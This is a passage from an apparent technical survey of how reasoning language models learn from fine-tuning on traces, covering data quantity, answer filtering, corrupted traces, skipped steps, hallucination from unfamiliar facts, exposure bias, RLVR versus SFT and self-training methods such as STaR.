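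The two projects seem to disagree about how much the quantity of data matters. Muennighoff and colleagues gained almost nothing from 59 times as much data, while Guha and colleagues saw scores climb steadily from 316 examples to 31,600. But the s1 comparison is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full pool, and nearly half of that pool is questions that the difficulty filter had rejected. SFT on a thousand examples can improve a model a lot, but it can achieve more with other training sets. A 32-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, far above the 50.0% from training on s1K.

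Projects typically cut traces off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, according to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026). The number of training passes usually depends on the size of the training set. Hwang and colleagues, for example, made five passes over 1,000 examples but one over 100,000.

### Does checking the answers help?

An earlier OpenThoughts set, with 114,000 questions, contained only traces whose answers matched a stored answer or whose code passed its tests. For OpenThoughts3, Guha and colleagues tested whether such filters helped. They generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. In mathematics, training on a random half of the answers gave an average score of 41.6, while training on answers that a GPT model had verified gave 40.0. The gap was wider on the mathematics tests alone (64.8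 against 61.4). No filter in any subject clearly beat keeping everything, so they dropped filtering.

One likely reason removing errors did not help is that wrong answers cluster on hard problems, so filtering them out also makes the training set easier. Guha and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A correct answer is also weak evidence of correct steps. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read 20 solutions by Gemma-2-27B, ten with right answers and ten with wrong ones. Four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed, and six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems. One problem was to count the ways a student can choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The model split the choices into three overlapping cases, counted some selections twice, and added 3 + 3 + 3 to get 9, which happens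 to be correct. An answer check would keep this solution and discard a sound one with a mistake in the last line.

### Damaging traces on purpose

If half the solutions in a good training set can be wrong, the student must be learning something other than the answers. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what by damaging 4,618 correct mathematics traces by QwQ-32B-Preview in different ways and training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. In some versions, they changed the content of the steps by replacing digits with random ones or removing sentences with words such as "wait" and "but". In others, they changed how the steps fitted together by shuffling them, deleting some, or swapping in steps from correct traces for other problems. The table gives the trained model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests for each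 version.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.2% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| 100% of digits random | 2.7% |
| All "wait"-type sentences removed | 63.0% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| 67% of steps swapped for foreign ones | 52.0% |

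(For the untrained model, Li, Cao and colleagues print an average of 56.7%, but their four scores average 54.2%.)

They concluded that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The claim about structure is convincing, because students that picked up the vocabulary of self-correction gained little from it without a line of argument to correct. Students trained on shuffled traces opened more than 92% of their answers with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted used such words 45 times as often as the untrained model and were no more accurate.

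The claim about content goes too far, as the collapse at 100% shows. A simple explanation for why replacing 70% of the digits did so little damage is that the right digit was still the most common. If the replacements are random digits from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the 70%), and each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A student that learned these frequencies and wrote the most probable digit would still be right. At 100%, all ten digits are equally common and the traces contain no arithmetic to learn. On this account, the student tolerates random errors because they average out, which consistent errors would not do.

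*Shape of Thought* supports this. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write deliberately flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that reached the right answer. They then trained a small base model, Gemma-2-2B, and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. It scored 23% when none of the training solutions were deliberately flawed, 18% when a quarter were, 14% when half were, 12% when three quarters were, and 8% when all were, which is below the 12% it scored before training.

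The same work is better known for a more surprising finding, that training on model-written solutions that all end in a wrong answer worked better than training on human-written solutions. On MATH500, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% after training on human solutions, 19% after training on the model's wrong-answer solutions and 23% after training on right-answer ones. On GSM8K, the scores were 29%, 40% and 38%, from only 594 examples in each set. Training on human solutions did little for MATH500, since the untrained model also scored 17% with four worked examples in its prompt.

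In a separate experiment, Chandra and colleagues had the larger Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions while keeping them correct. This raised the 2-billion-parameter student from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter student from 30% to 37%, that student's best result from any set. They did not test paraphrases with errors, since they had asked for paraphrases that stayed correct and their wrong-answer traces were not paraphrases. In their survey, however, Yu and colleagues merge the two findings and describe paraphrases as beating human solutions even when the paraphrases contain errors.

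They attribute both results to the familiarity of model-written text. That may be part of it, but paraphrasing lowered the perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, a small change for a gain of seven points. And the wholly flawed solutions were just as familiar as the good ones, by the student's loss at the start of training, and gave the worst result of all. On Countdown, a puzzle where the player must combine given numbers to reach a target, right-answer traces gave 34% to 38% and wrong-answer traces 16% to 21%. Familiar wording seems to make a trace easier to learn from, whether what it teaches is sound or not. (All these scores are the highest that a student reached on the test during training, which flatters every set somewhat.)

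In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) tried the opposite approach to isolating style. They analysed 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model and found that 96.1% contained at least three of four kinds of turning point: noticing a mistake ("Wait"), checking ("Let me check"), trying another route ("What if") and pulling ideas together ("Now I see how"). They then prompted GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to imitate this pattern. They trained three student models on about 18,000 of its correct solutions and, for comparison, on as many from DeepSeek-R1. They also made two further training sets, one with GPT-4o's traces changed to end in wrong answers and one with R1's traces removed, leaving only questions and answers.

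| Training text | Llama 3B, MATH500 | Ministral 8B, MATH500 | Qwen 32B, MATH500 | Qwen 32B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% | 16.7% |
| R1 traces | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o in the same style | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% | 46.7% |
| The same, ending in wrong answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% | 26.7% |
| Questions and answers only | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% | 20.0% |

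The imitations were nearly as effective as the real traces, but this doesn't show that their style was the reason. GPT-4o's solutions were also correct and detailed, and Lippmann and Yang had no set of solutions it wrote to the same questions without the imposed style. They point out that even in the traces with wrong answers, the reasoning is correct until the end. The drop from the third row to the fourth, 14 to 16 points on MATH500 for the two smaller students, is large for a change meant to affect only the conclusion.

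### How much exploration to keep

Traces from reasoning models contain many abandoned ideas and repeated checks, but removing all of them is a mistake. When Li, Cao and colleagues trained their student on short, direct solutions from NuminaMath, its MATH500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Training it on long traces instead raised the score to 89.2%.

But some teachers explore more than is useful. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected traces from two teachers of similar ability, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, on the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems, and kept only those with correct answers. All four students did better with gpt-oss as the teacher. Averaged over five tests, the gain was about five points for the three Qwen models and 21 points for Llama-3.1-8B (50.5% against 29.5%). R1's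 traces were easier to fit, with a final training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 against 0.6 for gpt-oss, so choosing the teacher with the lower loss would have meant choosing the worse one.

To see why, the researchers had another model label every step. In R1's traces, 33.3% of the steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% continued the current one, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% for gpt-oss. R1 followed one proposal immediately with another 53% of the time, and gpt-oss did so 34% of the time. The students picked up these habits, and those that learned from R1 sometimes returned to dead ends they had already explored. The training loss on R1's traces was low because they contain more routine tokens, such as simple sums, which any student predicts almost perfectly.

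Two interventions support this explanation. Randomly deleting 10% of the steps hurt students of gpt-oss much more than students of R1, as one would expect if R1's traces contain more steps that lead nowhere. Li, Xi and colleagues also filtered R1's traces by the number of words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Keeping the half with the fewest raised Qwen3-8B's score from 57.4% to 59.6%, while keeping the half with the most gave 56.2%. The gain of 2.2 points is less than half of the 5.3-point gap between the two teachers for this student, so either gpt-oss's traces have other advantages or the word count is a poor measure of branching.

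Length is also a poor measure. Removing the longest 20% of R1's traces lowered scores by 2.9 to 6.5 points. Across a whole dataset, the longest traces mostly belong to the hardest problems, which are the ones worth keeping. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on AIME problems, the accuracy of two open reasoning models rises with the length of the trace, peaks and then falls, and that correct traces are shorter on average than incorrect ones. This pattern holds among attempts at the same problem, where a very long trace often means the model is not making progress. Even there, the pattern is of little use for choosing training data, since Guha and colleagues gained nothing by keeping the shortest answers.

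A developer can also shorten each trace. Cutting at a token limit removes the end, where the reasoning reaches its conclusion. Hwang and colleagues compared this with other ways of cutting, first on s1K-1.1, a later version of s1K with traces by R1. They split each trace at blank lines and kept the beginning, the end, or some of both. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 73.5% on three tests when trained on full traces, 73.7% on beginnings, 71.8% on ends, and 75.2% on beginnings and ends without the middle. When trained on 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% with full traces, 62.2% with beginnings, and 67.5% with beginnings and ends. In on-policy distillation, leaving the middle fifth out of the training signal raised the average from 61.2% to 63.4%.

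These gains are too small to show that the middle does harm, but cutting a fifth of the tokens without reducing accuracy is useful in itself. The cut may not work with every teacher. The traces came from R1 and QwQ, and the same cut might do more damage to gpt-oss's more tightly argued traces, given how much it hurt to randomly delete a tenth of their steps.

Having a language model compress the traces worked much worse. Students trained on traces that Claude had condensed averaged 60.1%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the rewriting disrupted both the wording and the structure of the reasoning. A crude cut, by contrast, leaves the remaining steps as the teacher wrote them.

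### A format that releases skill, or a procedure?

Muennighoff and colleagues think that their student could already reason because it had seen a lot of reasoning in its original training, and that 1,000 examples only activated this ability. On this view, SFT teaches the student a format in which it writes at length, tries things, checks them and goes back. Alternatively, the student may learn procedures it did not have before, which it can then apply to new problems.

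Several results support the first reading. Li, Cao and colleagues got the same improvement when they trained fewer than 5% of the parameters. Their fine-tuned students solved about as many problems in one attempt as the untrained versions did in two to sixteen, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Llama-3.1-8B, which before fine-tuning solved less than 10% of one olympiad set with eight attempts at each problem, gained very little from the training.

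In Lippmann and Yang's study, GPT-4o solved 5 of the 30 AIME problems when writing in the imposed style, while the Qwen student trained on its solutions solved 14. The student can hardly have learned the extra skill from GPT-4o.

The effect of large datasets is harder to explain this way. A student should pick up a format from a few thousand examples, yet the OpenThoughts scores kept rising well past that. Llama-3.1-8B, which gained so little from 17,000 R1 traces, reached 53.8% on AIME 2024 after Li, Xi and colleagues trained it on half a million problems with gpt-oss's traces. The teacher and the tests also changed, but this no longer looks like the release of a skill the model already had. It is also hard to explain a result on prompting if the traces mainly teach a format. Du and colleagues' base model scored three times as high after training on twenty QwQ traces as it did with twenty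 in its prompt, although the prompt showed the format too. A prompt may just be a weak way to establish a format.

Most plausibly, a small set of traces mainly changes how a capable model uses what it already knows, while a large set adds to what it can do. Yu and colleagues list studies on both sides and note that most of the evidence is correlational, because longer traces also differ in structure, difficulty and teacher.

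A better experiment would sample the model thousands of times per problem before fine-tuning, then see whether the fine-tuned model solves any problem that the original never did. AIME is a bad test for this because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have about a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. The experiment would need problems with answers too long to guess, or a check on the steps of each solution.

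An experiment that would fill the gap in Lippmann and Yang's would have the same teacher solve the same problems with and without the exploratory style, in sound and unsound versions of about equal length. If the style brings out a skill the model already has, unsound traces in that style should help nearly as much as sound ones.

The most direct test would use a procedure that no model has been trained on, such as arithmetic with an invented operation. One group of student models would train on traces that apply the operation's rule correctly, and another on traces with the same wording and length that apply a different rule each time. Both groups would see the same format, but only the first could learn the procedure. Testing the models on problems longer than any in training would show whether the first group had learned it.

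## Why copied steps can exceed what the model can do

A model fine-tuned on terse solutions such as (13 − 2 × 2) / 3 = 3 learns to write the result whether or not it can do the calculation in one pass. On a new problem, it may therefore write an overreaching step, which is a step it could not reliably work out from the text before it.

Whether a step overreaches depends on the model as well as the text, because a step that is easy for the teacher that wrote it may be out of reach for the student. A student's overreaching step can still be correct by luck. Researchers have several names for this problem and related ones. A "thought leap" is a place in the training text where a solution skips work between one line and the next. A "learnability gap", a term from *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, is a small student's failure to benefit from a strong teacher's traces. A "hallucinated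 step" is one that the student makes up in its own output. Imitation can lead to hallucinated steps even when every training trace is correct.

### Work that the solution skips

Take a solution with six steps. Given everything that comes before, the student gets five of them right 95% of the time each, but the remaining one skips some work, and the student gets it right only 10% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the student completes the solution without error with probability

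$$0.95^5 \times 0.10 \approx 0.08.$$

Now replace the leap with three smaller steps that succeed 80% of the time each:

$$0.95^5 \times 0.80^3 \approx 0.40.$$

The solution is longer but succeeds five times as often. Replacing the 10% step with three smaller ones would help even if each succeeded only half the time, since 0.5³ is 12.5%. Extra detail elsewhere doesn't help. For example, splitting one of the 95% steps into three steps that each succeed 98% of the time lowers its success rate to 94%.

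Most of the SFT update goes into the leap, making the skipped result more probable. If each step were a single token, the five easy steps would each add about 0.05 to the loss and the leap would add 2.3, nine tenths of the total. The student may find a way to compute the result in one pass, in which case the step is no longer beyond its ability. Otherwise, it can lower the loss by memorising the results in the training set or learning what sort of number usually appears there. Because the training text shows no calculation at that point, such a student writes a plausible number on a new problem and carries on.

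Careful writing can't fully prevent this, because the writer doesn't know which steps are easy for the model. In the lecture that used the apples problem, Karpathy added that a labeller may use knowledge the model lacks, which then appears in the solution as a sudden leap. The labeller may also fail to use mathematics and physics that the model does know. Karpathy's December 2025 essay, *2025 LLM Year in Review*, extends the point to recovering from mistakes, because it is also unclear what a good recovery looks like for a model.

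*Mind the Gap* (2025) illustrates a leap with the question of how many times someone must throw a pair of eight-sided dice to be certain that some total comes up twice. A solution might go straight to the number 15 without explaining that there are 15 possible totals, from 2 to 16, so a total must repeat by the sixteenth throw. The paper formally defines a thought leap as any pair of neighbouring steps for which a function $V(s_k, s_{k+1})$ is false. $V$ is true if the transition between the steps is sound and detailed enough. It does not depend on the student, although a transition that is detailed enough for a large model may not be for a small one.

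To measure the damage, the researchers deleted random intermediate steps from MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 math problems with solutions, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version. They always kept the last step, which explains the answer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Steps deleted from each solution | After 200 updates | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 70.5% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 66.6% |
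| 2 | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 3 | 39.8% | 48.4% |
| All but the last | 13.7% | 17.7% |

With three steps missing, the score varied between 27% and 48% in the second half of training, so the size of that drop is uncertain, but the ordering of the scores is clear. The same model scored 54% with no fine-tuning and four worked examples in its prompt, though with a slightly more lenient check of the answers. Training on solutions with large gaps therefore seems to have been worse than not fine-tuning. However, random deletion can remove a result that a later line relies on, whereas a human expert normally leaves out only what another expert could fill in.

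The researchers then filled gaps in existing datasets. They took complete solutions, removed one to three steps from most of them, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model, CoT-Bridge, to find each gap and write the missing steps. CoT-Bridge added about two steps per solution to MetaMathQA and NuminaMath. Llama-3.1-8B's average over six mathematics tests rose from 43.9% to 49.7% when it trained on the filled-in NuminaMath instead of the original, and from 33.1% to 34.4% with the filled-in MetaMathQA. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 3.4 points with either filled-in dataset.

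Those gains could come from longer solutions, or from having a good mathematics model write part of the text. A control experiment inserted steps at random positions instead. This reduced the gain from 3.4 points to 0.6 for the Qwen model on NuminaMath, and removed it for Llama on MetaMathQA. But Qwen on MetaMathQA still gained 1.8 points with random insertion, compared with 3.4 originally. So the position usually matters, as the arithmetic above suggests, but some of the benefit probably comes from the extra text itself. After the same reinforcement learning, the Qwen model that had started from filled-in NuminaMath solutions still did better, averaging 64.0% against 60.9% for the one that had started from the originals.

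### Facts that the student does not know

A solution can also depend on a fact the student never learned, such as a little-known theorem. Smaller steps do not help, because no amount of calculation will produce the fact.

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. The Decoder reports his example of a training question that asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model already knows the film is called *Solo*, training on the answer teaches it to state what it knows, but if it doesn't, training teaches it to produce a title without knowing one. The person who writes the answer can't tell whether the model knows it.

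Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, applied the argument to distillation. The student learns from its teacher when to answer and when to decline, but the two models know different things. The student therefore learns to make up answers to questions that only the teacher could answer, and may also learn to decline questions that it could have answered. The post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues more generally that imitation makes a model overconfident when the demonstrator knows more than it does and underconfident when the demonstrator knows less. Copying a trace could have either effect, since the trace contains both the teacher's confident claims and its doubts.

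One reader objected to Goldberg's argument by citing OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an early assistant model. In those results, the models trained only with SFT made things up less often than either the base models or the models trained further by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Two later studies help explain how both sides could be right.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which facts Google's PaLM 2-S model already knew. They asked it each factual question 170 times, with varying prompts and some random sampling, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

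The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data (the early stopping point). By then it had learned only a few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out of the training set made almost no difference, but they lowered accuracy with further training. After 50 passes, a model trained only on unknown facts answered 25.8% of the test questions correctly, down from 37.5% at the early stopping point. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained on facts that the original model had sometimes got right scored 43.6% at the early stopping point and 43.2% after 50 passes. One trained only on facts that the original model had always got right scored lower, at 40.5% and 40.0%.

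Across all their training runs, Gekhman and colleagues could predict test accuracy quite well from a simple formula,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, as shares of the training set. Learning an unknown fact did about as much harm as learning a known one did good. Developers can stop training early or remove the unknown facts. The five passes that Hwang and colleagues made over their small set of traces would count as early stopping here, although that threshold may be different for long traces.

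The other study looked at what a model says when it doesn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (first released in 2024), proposed that it falls back on a blind guess. For training examples that it can't answer from knowledge, the model can still reduce its loss by learning which answers are common among them, whatever the question:

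$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i),$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$, and $L$ is the loss. At test time the model should drift towards $P_{\text{unf}}$ as questions become less familiar.

The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. When half of the unfamiliar training questions had B as their answer and the other half had C, the model divided its guesses on unfamiliar test questions between B and C. On familiar questions it still favoured the right letter. With trivia questions, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model then said this more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, the model still declined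 some questions, but no more often when it didn't know the answer.

Reinforcement learning did not automatically stop the model from guessing. With a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or declining, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When there was no penalty for declining, it declined. RLVR with rewards of 1 and 0 also encourages guessing, because declining gets the same reward as a wrong answer and a guess might be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes this criticism of post-training in general.

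Kang and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues both trained on short answers, so applying their findings to reasoning traces is an inference. Later research has also mostly used questions that a model answers from memory, according to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). It also summarises a finding that after a model learns new facts, the words of their answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. If reasoning works the same way, a student that reaches a step it can't work out will write whatever usually appears at such points in its training traces, perhaps a small whole number or the name of a well-known theorem. Researchers could test this by adapting the method of Gekhman and colleagues to steps. They would have the student continue each training trace many times from just before a given step, class the step as out of reach if the student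 never arrives at its result, and train with and without such steps.

### Mistakes that the student never sees

When a student model works alone, it must continue from its own text, errors included, but it never has to do this in SFT. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a student trained only on its teacher's traces gets no practice in recovering from the flawed intermediate states it will produce, so errors can accumulate.

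Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the student gets each one right 98% of the time when all the earlier steps are right. The chance of a perfect solution is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The number of wrong steps depends heavily on whether the student recovers after a mistake. If it always recovers immediately, it gets one step wrong on average, but if every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 19.

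In 2010 the roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general bound of this kind. If a learner departs from the expert's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations the expert would meet, its expected extra loss over $T$ steps can be on the order of $\varepsilon T^2$. For a learner that always recovered quickly, it would be on the order of $\varepsilon T$. The additional factor of $T$ arises because one early mistake can put the learner in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task.

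The 36% figure is an illustration rather than a forecast for language models, because it assumes that errors are independent and never repaired. Real errors cluster on hard problems, and models that write "wait" and go back do repair some of their mistakes. If the student fixed four out of five of its mistakes, the effective error rate would drop from 2% to 0.4% per step, and the chance of ending with a sound solution would rise to about 82%.

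A model can hardly learn to correct mistakes from solutions that contain none. Traces from reasoning models do contain corrections, but of the teacher's mistakes, and a weaker student will make others. Exposure bias can therefore make a reasonable step too hard for the student. In the apples problem, the student may easily finish after writing 2 × 2 = 4, but after writing 2 × 2 = 5 it can reach the right price only by noticing the error or asserting something that does not follow. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the traces, reduces exposure bias.

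### Solutions without dead ends

Polished solutions also leave out whole approaches that failed. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves how harmful this omission can be in a simple model that treats reasoning as a search through a maze.

A single path leads from the start to a fork, where the maze divides into $W$ branches. Each branch is a chain of $K$ stages that ends in a leaf, and one of the leaves is the target. Within a stage, $L$ parallel paths join the same two points. The model chooses each move based only on its current path and direction, so its choices don't depend on which branches it has tried or which leaf is the target. It therefore has to go down branches until it happens to reach the target. Before fine-tuning, it picks at random among the possible moves.

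SFT then trains the model on the shortest routes from the start to the leaves. These routes only go forward, so the model learns to keep going forward and learns nothing about retreating. If it enters a wrong branch, it quickly reaches the leaf, turns round, and starts back. Each time it has retreated across a stage, one path leads further back and $L$ paths lead forward again, and it still chooses among them at random. If it picks any of the $L$, its training to go forward takes it all the way back to the same leaf. To escape, it has to pick the single backward path at one stage after another, which is unlikely.

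RLVR rewards the model for reaching the target and penalizes every move. The model's own attempts include many failed branches, so training also affects what it does while facing backward. Wei and Kim prove that it learns to keep advancing when facing forward and to keep retreating when facing backward. Its expected search time then grows in proportion to $WK$, while the SFT model's grows in proportion to $WL^K$.

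Early in training, the model can be pushed the wrong way in the middle of a branch, because facing backward there can mean two things. The model may be returning from a wrong leaf, or it may have turned around by accident on the way to the right one. As it learns to avoid these accidental turns, facing backward becomes a reliable sign that the branch has failed, and the model learns to leave the branch.

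In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 stages and 5 parallel paths, the trained RLVR model needed about 900 moves on average. For the SFT model, the factor $L^K$ alone is about 30 billion. A standard formula for random walks gives about 50,000 moves for the model before fine-tuning. In this maze, imitating perfect solutions is much worse than not fine-tuning at all, because it makes the model better at going down every branch, including the wrong ones, but no better at coming back.

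If an outside program stops the SFT model from using the same path twice in the same direction, its search time falls to the order of $WKL$. This removes the exponential growth, but the model is still slower than the RLVR model by a factor of $L$. A new student trained with ordinary SFT on the RLVR model's traces also needs only time of the order of $WK$. The original SFT model's weakness therefore comes from its training text, and imitation works well here once the traces show how to leave a dead end.

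The theorem's assumptions favour RLVR in some respects. Its SFT data contain no exploration, which is true of textbook solutions but not of traces from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ. The untrained model also always finds the target if it searches for long enough, so there are no problems on which every RLVR attempt fails. And the model is a table of transition probabilities, whereas a transformer can read its earlier attempts and may recognise that it has already tried a branch. The argument still explains why failed attempts are worth including when training language models, but the exponential gap may not hold for them.

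*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) reports supporting results from a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on puzzles such as Countdown and Sudoku. Training on artificial traces with explicit backtracking prepared the model better for reinforcement learning, as long as the amount of backtracking suited the difficulty of the puzzle. That condition is consistent with the evidence that R1's traces explore more than is useful for student models.

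### When the copied trace becomes too long

Including dead ends makes traces longer, and a student may be unable to sustain a long trace even if every step is small. To test this in *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", each with a machine-checkable proof that it is true or false. A fixed search procedure wrote the proofs, which include its dead ends.

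They fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families in two ways. Trace models learned to write the proof and then the verdict, and direct models learned to give the verdict immediately. Both trained on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median, and the test used statements with longer proofs. The problems came from four families:

- Two families were broad, with a great variety of statements and fairly short proofs. One allowed any statement, and the other allowed only "if ... then".
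- Two were narrow. One asked in effect whether a given statement appears in a list. The other concerned fitting pigeons into holes when each pigeon can use only some of the holes, and its proofs were by far the longest.

Trace models generally did better on the broad families, especially at larger sizes. The direct models did better on the narrow families, by as much as 50 percentage points on the pigeon problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. This is surprising because written steps should help most when a problem needs many of them.

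The trace models gave fewer wrong verdicts than the direct models, but they often failed to finish their proofs on the long problems. A direct model always answers, and with only two possible verdicts, even a guess has a good chance of being right. The 50-point gap therefore exaggerates how much better the direct models were at judging the statements, though an unfinished proof still leaves the user without an answer. Tong and colleagues also checked the written proofs by machine and found that a right verdict did not guarantee a valid proof.

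To study the cause, they trained a one-layer transformer on a simpler task, deciding whether one symbol leads to another along one of several separate chains. On distances longer than any in training, the direct model's accuracy fell with the square of the number of chains, while the trace model's did not fall. The trace model did worse with longer chains. Doubling the network's width doubled the chain length that a direct model could handle, but increased it by a factor of only about 1.4 for a trace model. They attribute this to dilution, meaning that a smaller share of a longer trace bears on the answer.

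The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary for general readers, also attributes the logic results to dilution. The paper it summarizes is more cautious, treating the small task as an analogy and identifying unfinished proofs as an important cause of failure in the large models. That is a different problem from misreading a finished proof. Either problem would limit how far Wei and Kim's distillation result applies in practice, because their model looks only at its current position, so a longer trace takes more time but never causes errors.

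All the trace models in the logic experiments copied formal proofs from a search that tried its options in a fixed order, however long that took. The study did not include a model trained on its own successful attempts, which could have looked for shorter proofs or for proofs with steps it could carry out more easily. The experiments therefore do not show that reasoning models in general should answer long problems directly.

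## Training a model on its own solutions

A model that trains on its own solutions never has to imitate a step it could not produce. Some of its steps may have been lucky guesses, though, and researchers still need a way to choose which attempts it should learn from. The main methods all do this by checking final answers. They differ in how many attempts they sample for each problem, how often they sample new ones, and whether they use the failed attempts.

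### Fine-tuning on successes

The self-taught reasoner is the simplest of these methods. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and large sets of questions with answers. They needed written traces for only a few examples. Their procedure is a loop:

1. With the worked examples in its prompt, the model writes a trace and an answer for every question.
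2. A program discards the traces that end in a wrong answer.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on the remaining traces.
4. The fine-tuned model answers the questions again, and the loop repeats until accuracy stops rising.

Each round starts training from the original weights to limit overfitting, so only the traces improve between rounds. The table shows results on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question.

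| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger than GPT-J, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning to answer directly. GPT-J trained with STaR came close, although it never trained on the questions it failed to solve. The loop needs a model that can solve some problems at the start, and GPT-2, which is older and weaker, never began to improve, even on arithmetic. When Zelikman and colleagues taught GPT-J to add, it learned in stages, usually doing badly on numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter.

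### Reasons for a known answer

A question the model fails gives the loop nothing to train on. For these questions, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked for a trace leading to it, which they called rationalization. They then removed the hint and trained the model as if it had found the trace unaided. The model learned to add much faster this way, with accuracy on two-digit sums rising from under 1% to 32% after one round. It also learned sums of several lengths at once. On GSM8K, rationalization contributed only 0.5% of the training questions and made little difference.

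The risk is that a hint can produce reasoning that makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer. Suppose a developer samples traces without a hint and keeps those that reach the right answer $y$. A trace $r$ then appears in the training set with probability

$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

These are traces the model would write anyway, reweighted by how reliably they lead to $y$. A model with the answer in its prompt would write traces in the same proportions only if it used the hint exactly as this formula does, and nothing in its training ensures that. It may instead write a justification for the answer. Told that an apple costs 3 dollars, it could take five pieces of fruit, subtract 2 dollars for an orange, and get 3. Without the hint, there is no reason to choose that subtraction, so the hint has produced an overreaching step, just as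 an expert's unstated knowledge can.

Some of STaR's successful traces did follow this pattern, with a statement that the answer must have the property named in the question and then that the chosen option has it, but no explanation why. Crowd workers preferred STaR's traces to those of the original GPT-J, but that test did not compare training with and without rationalization. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) report in *Beyond Human Data* that rationalization substantially increased the number of solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning in their preliminary experiments. They give no figures, but they left rationalization out of their own method.

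### Several solutions to each problem

Another way to get more training traces is to sample more attempts and choose tokens more randomly. Zelikman and colleagues found that this made GPT-J worse, because more attempts reached the right answer by bad reasoning. On addition problems, the model's written working eventually became meaningless.

Training a model on its own solutions worked better with stronger models. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples many attempts per problem and keeps several correct ones that use different calculations. For one problem with the answer 10, some of the kept solutions used two calculations and others combined them into one. The method runs for a single round.

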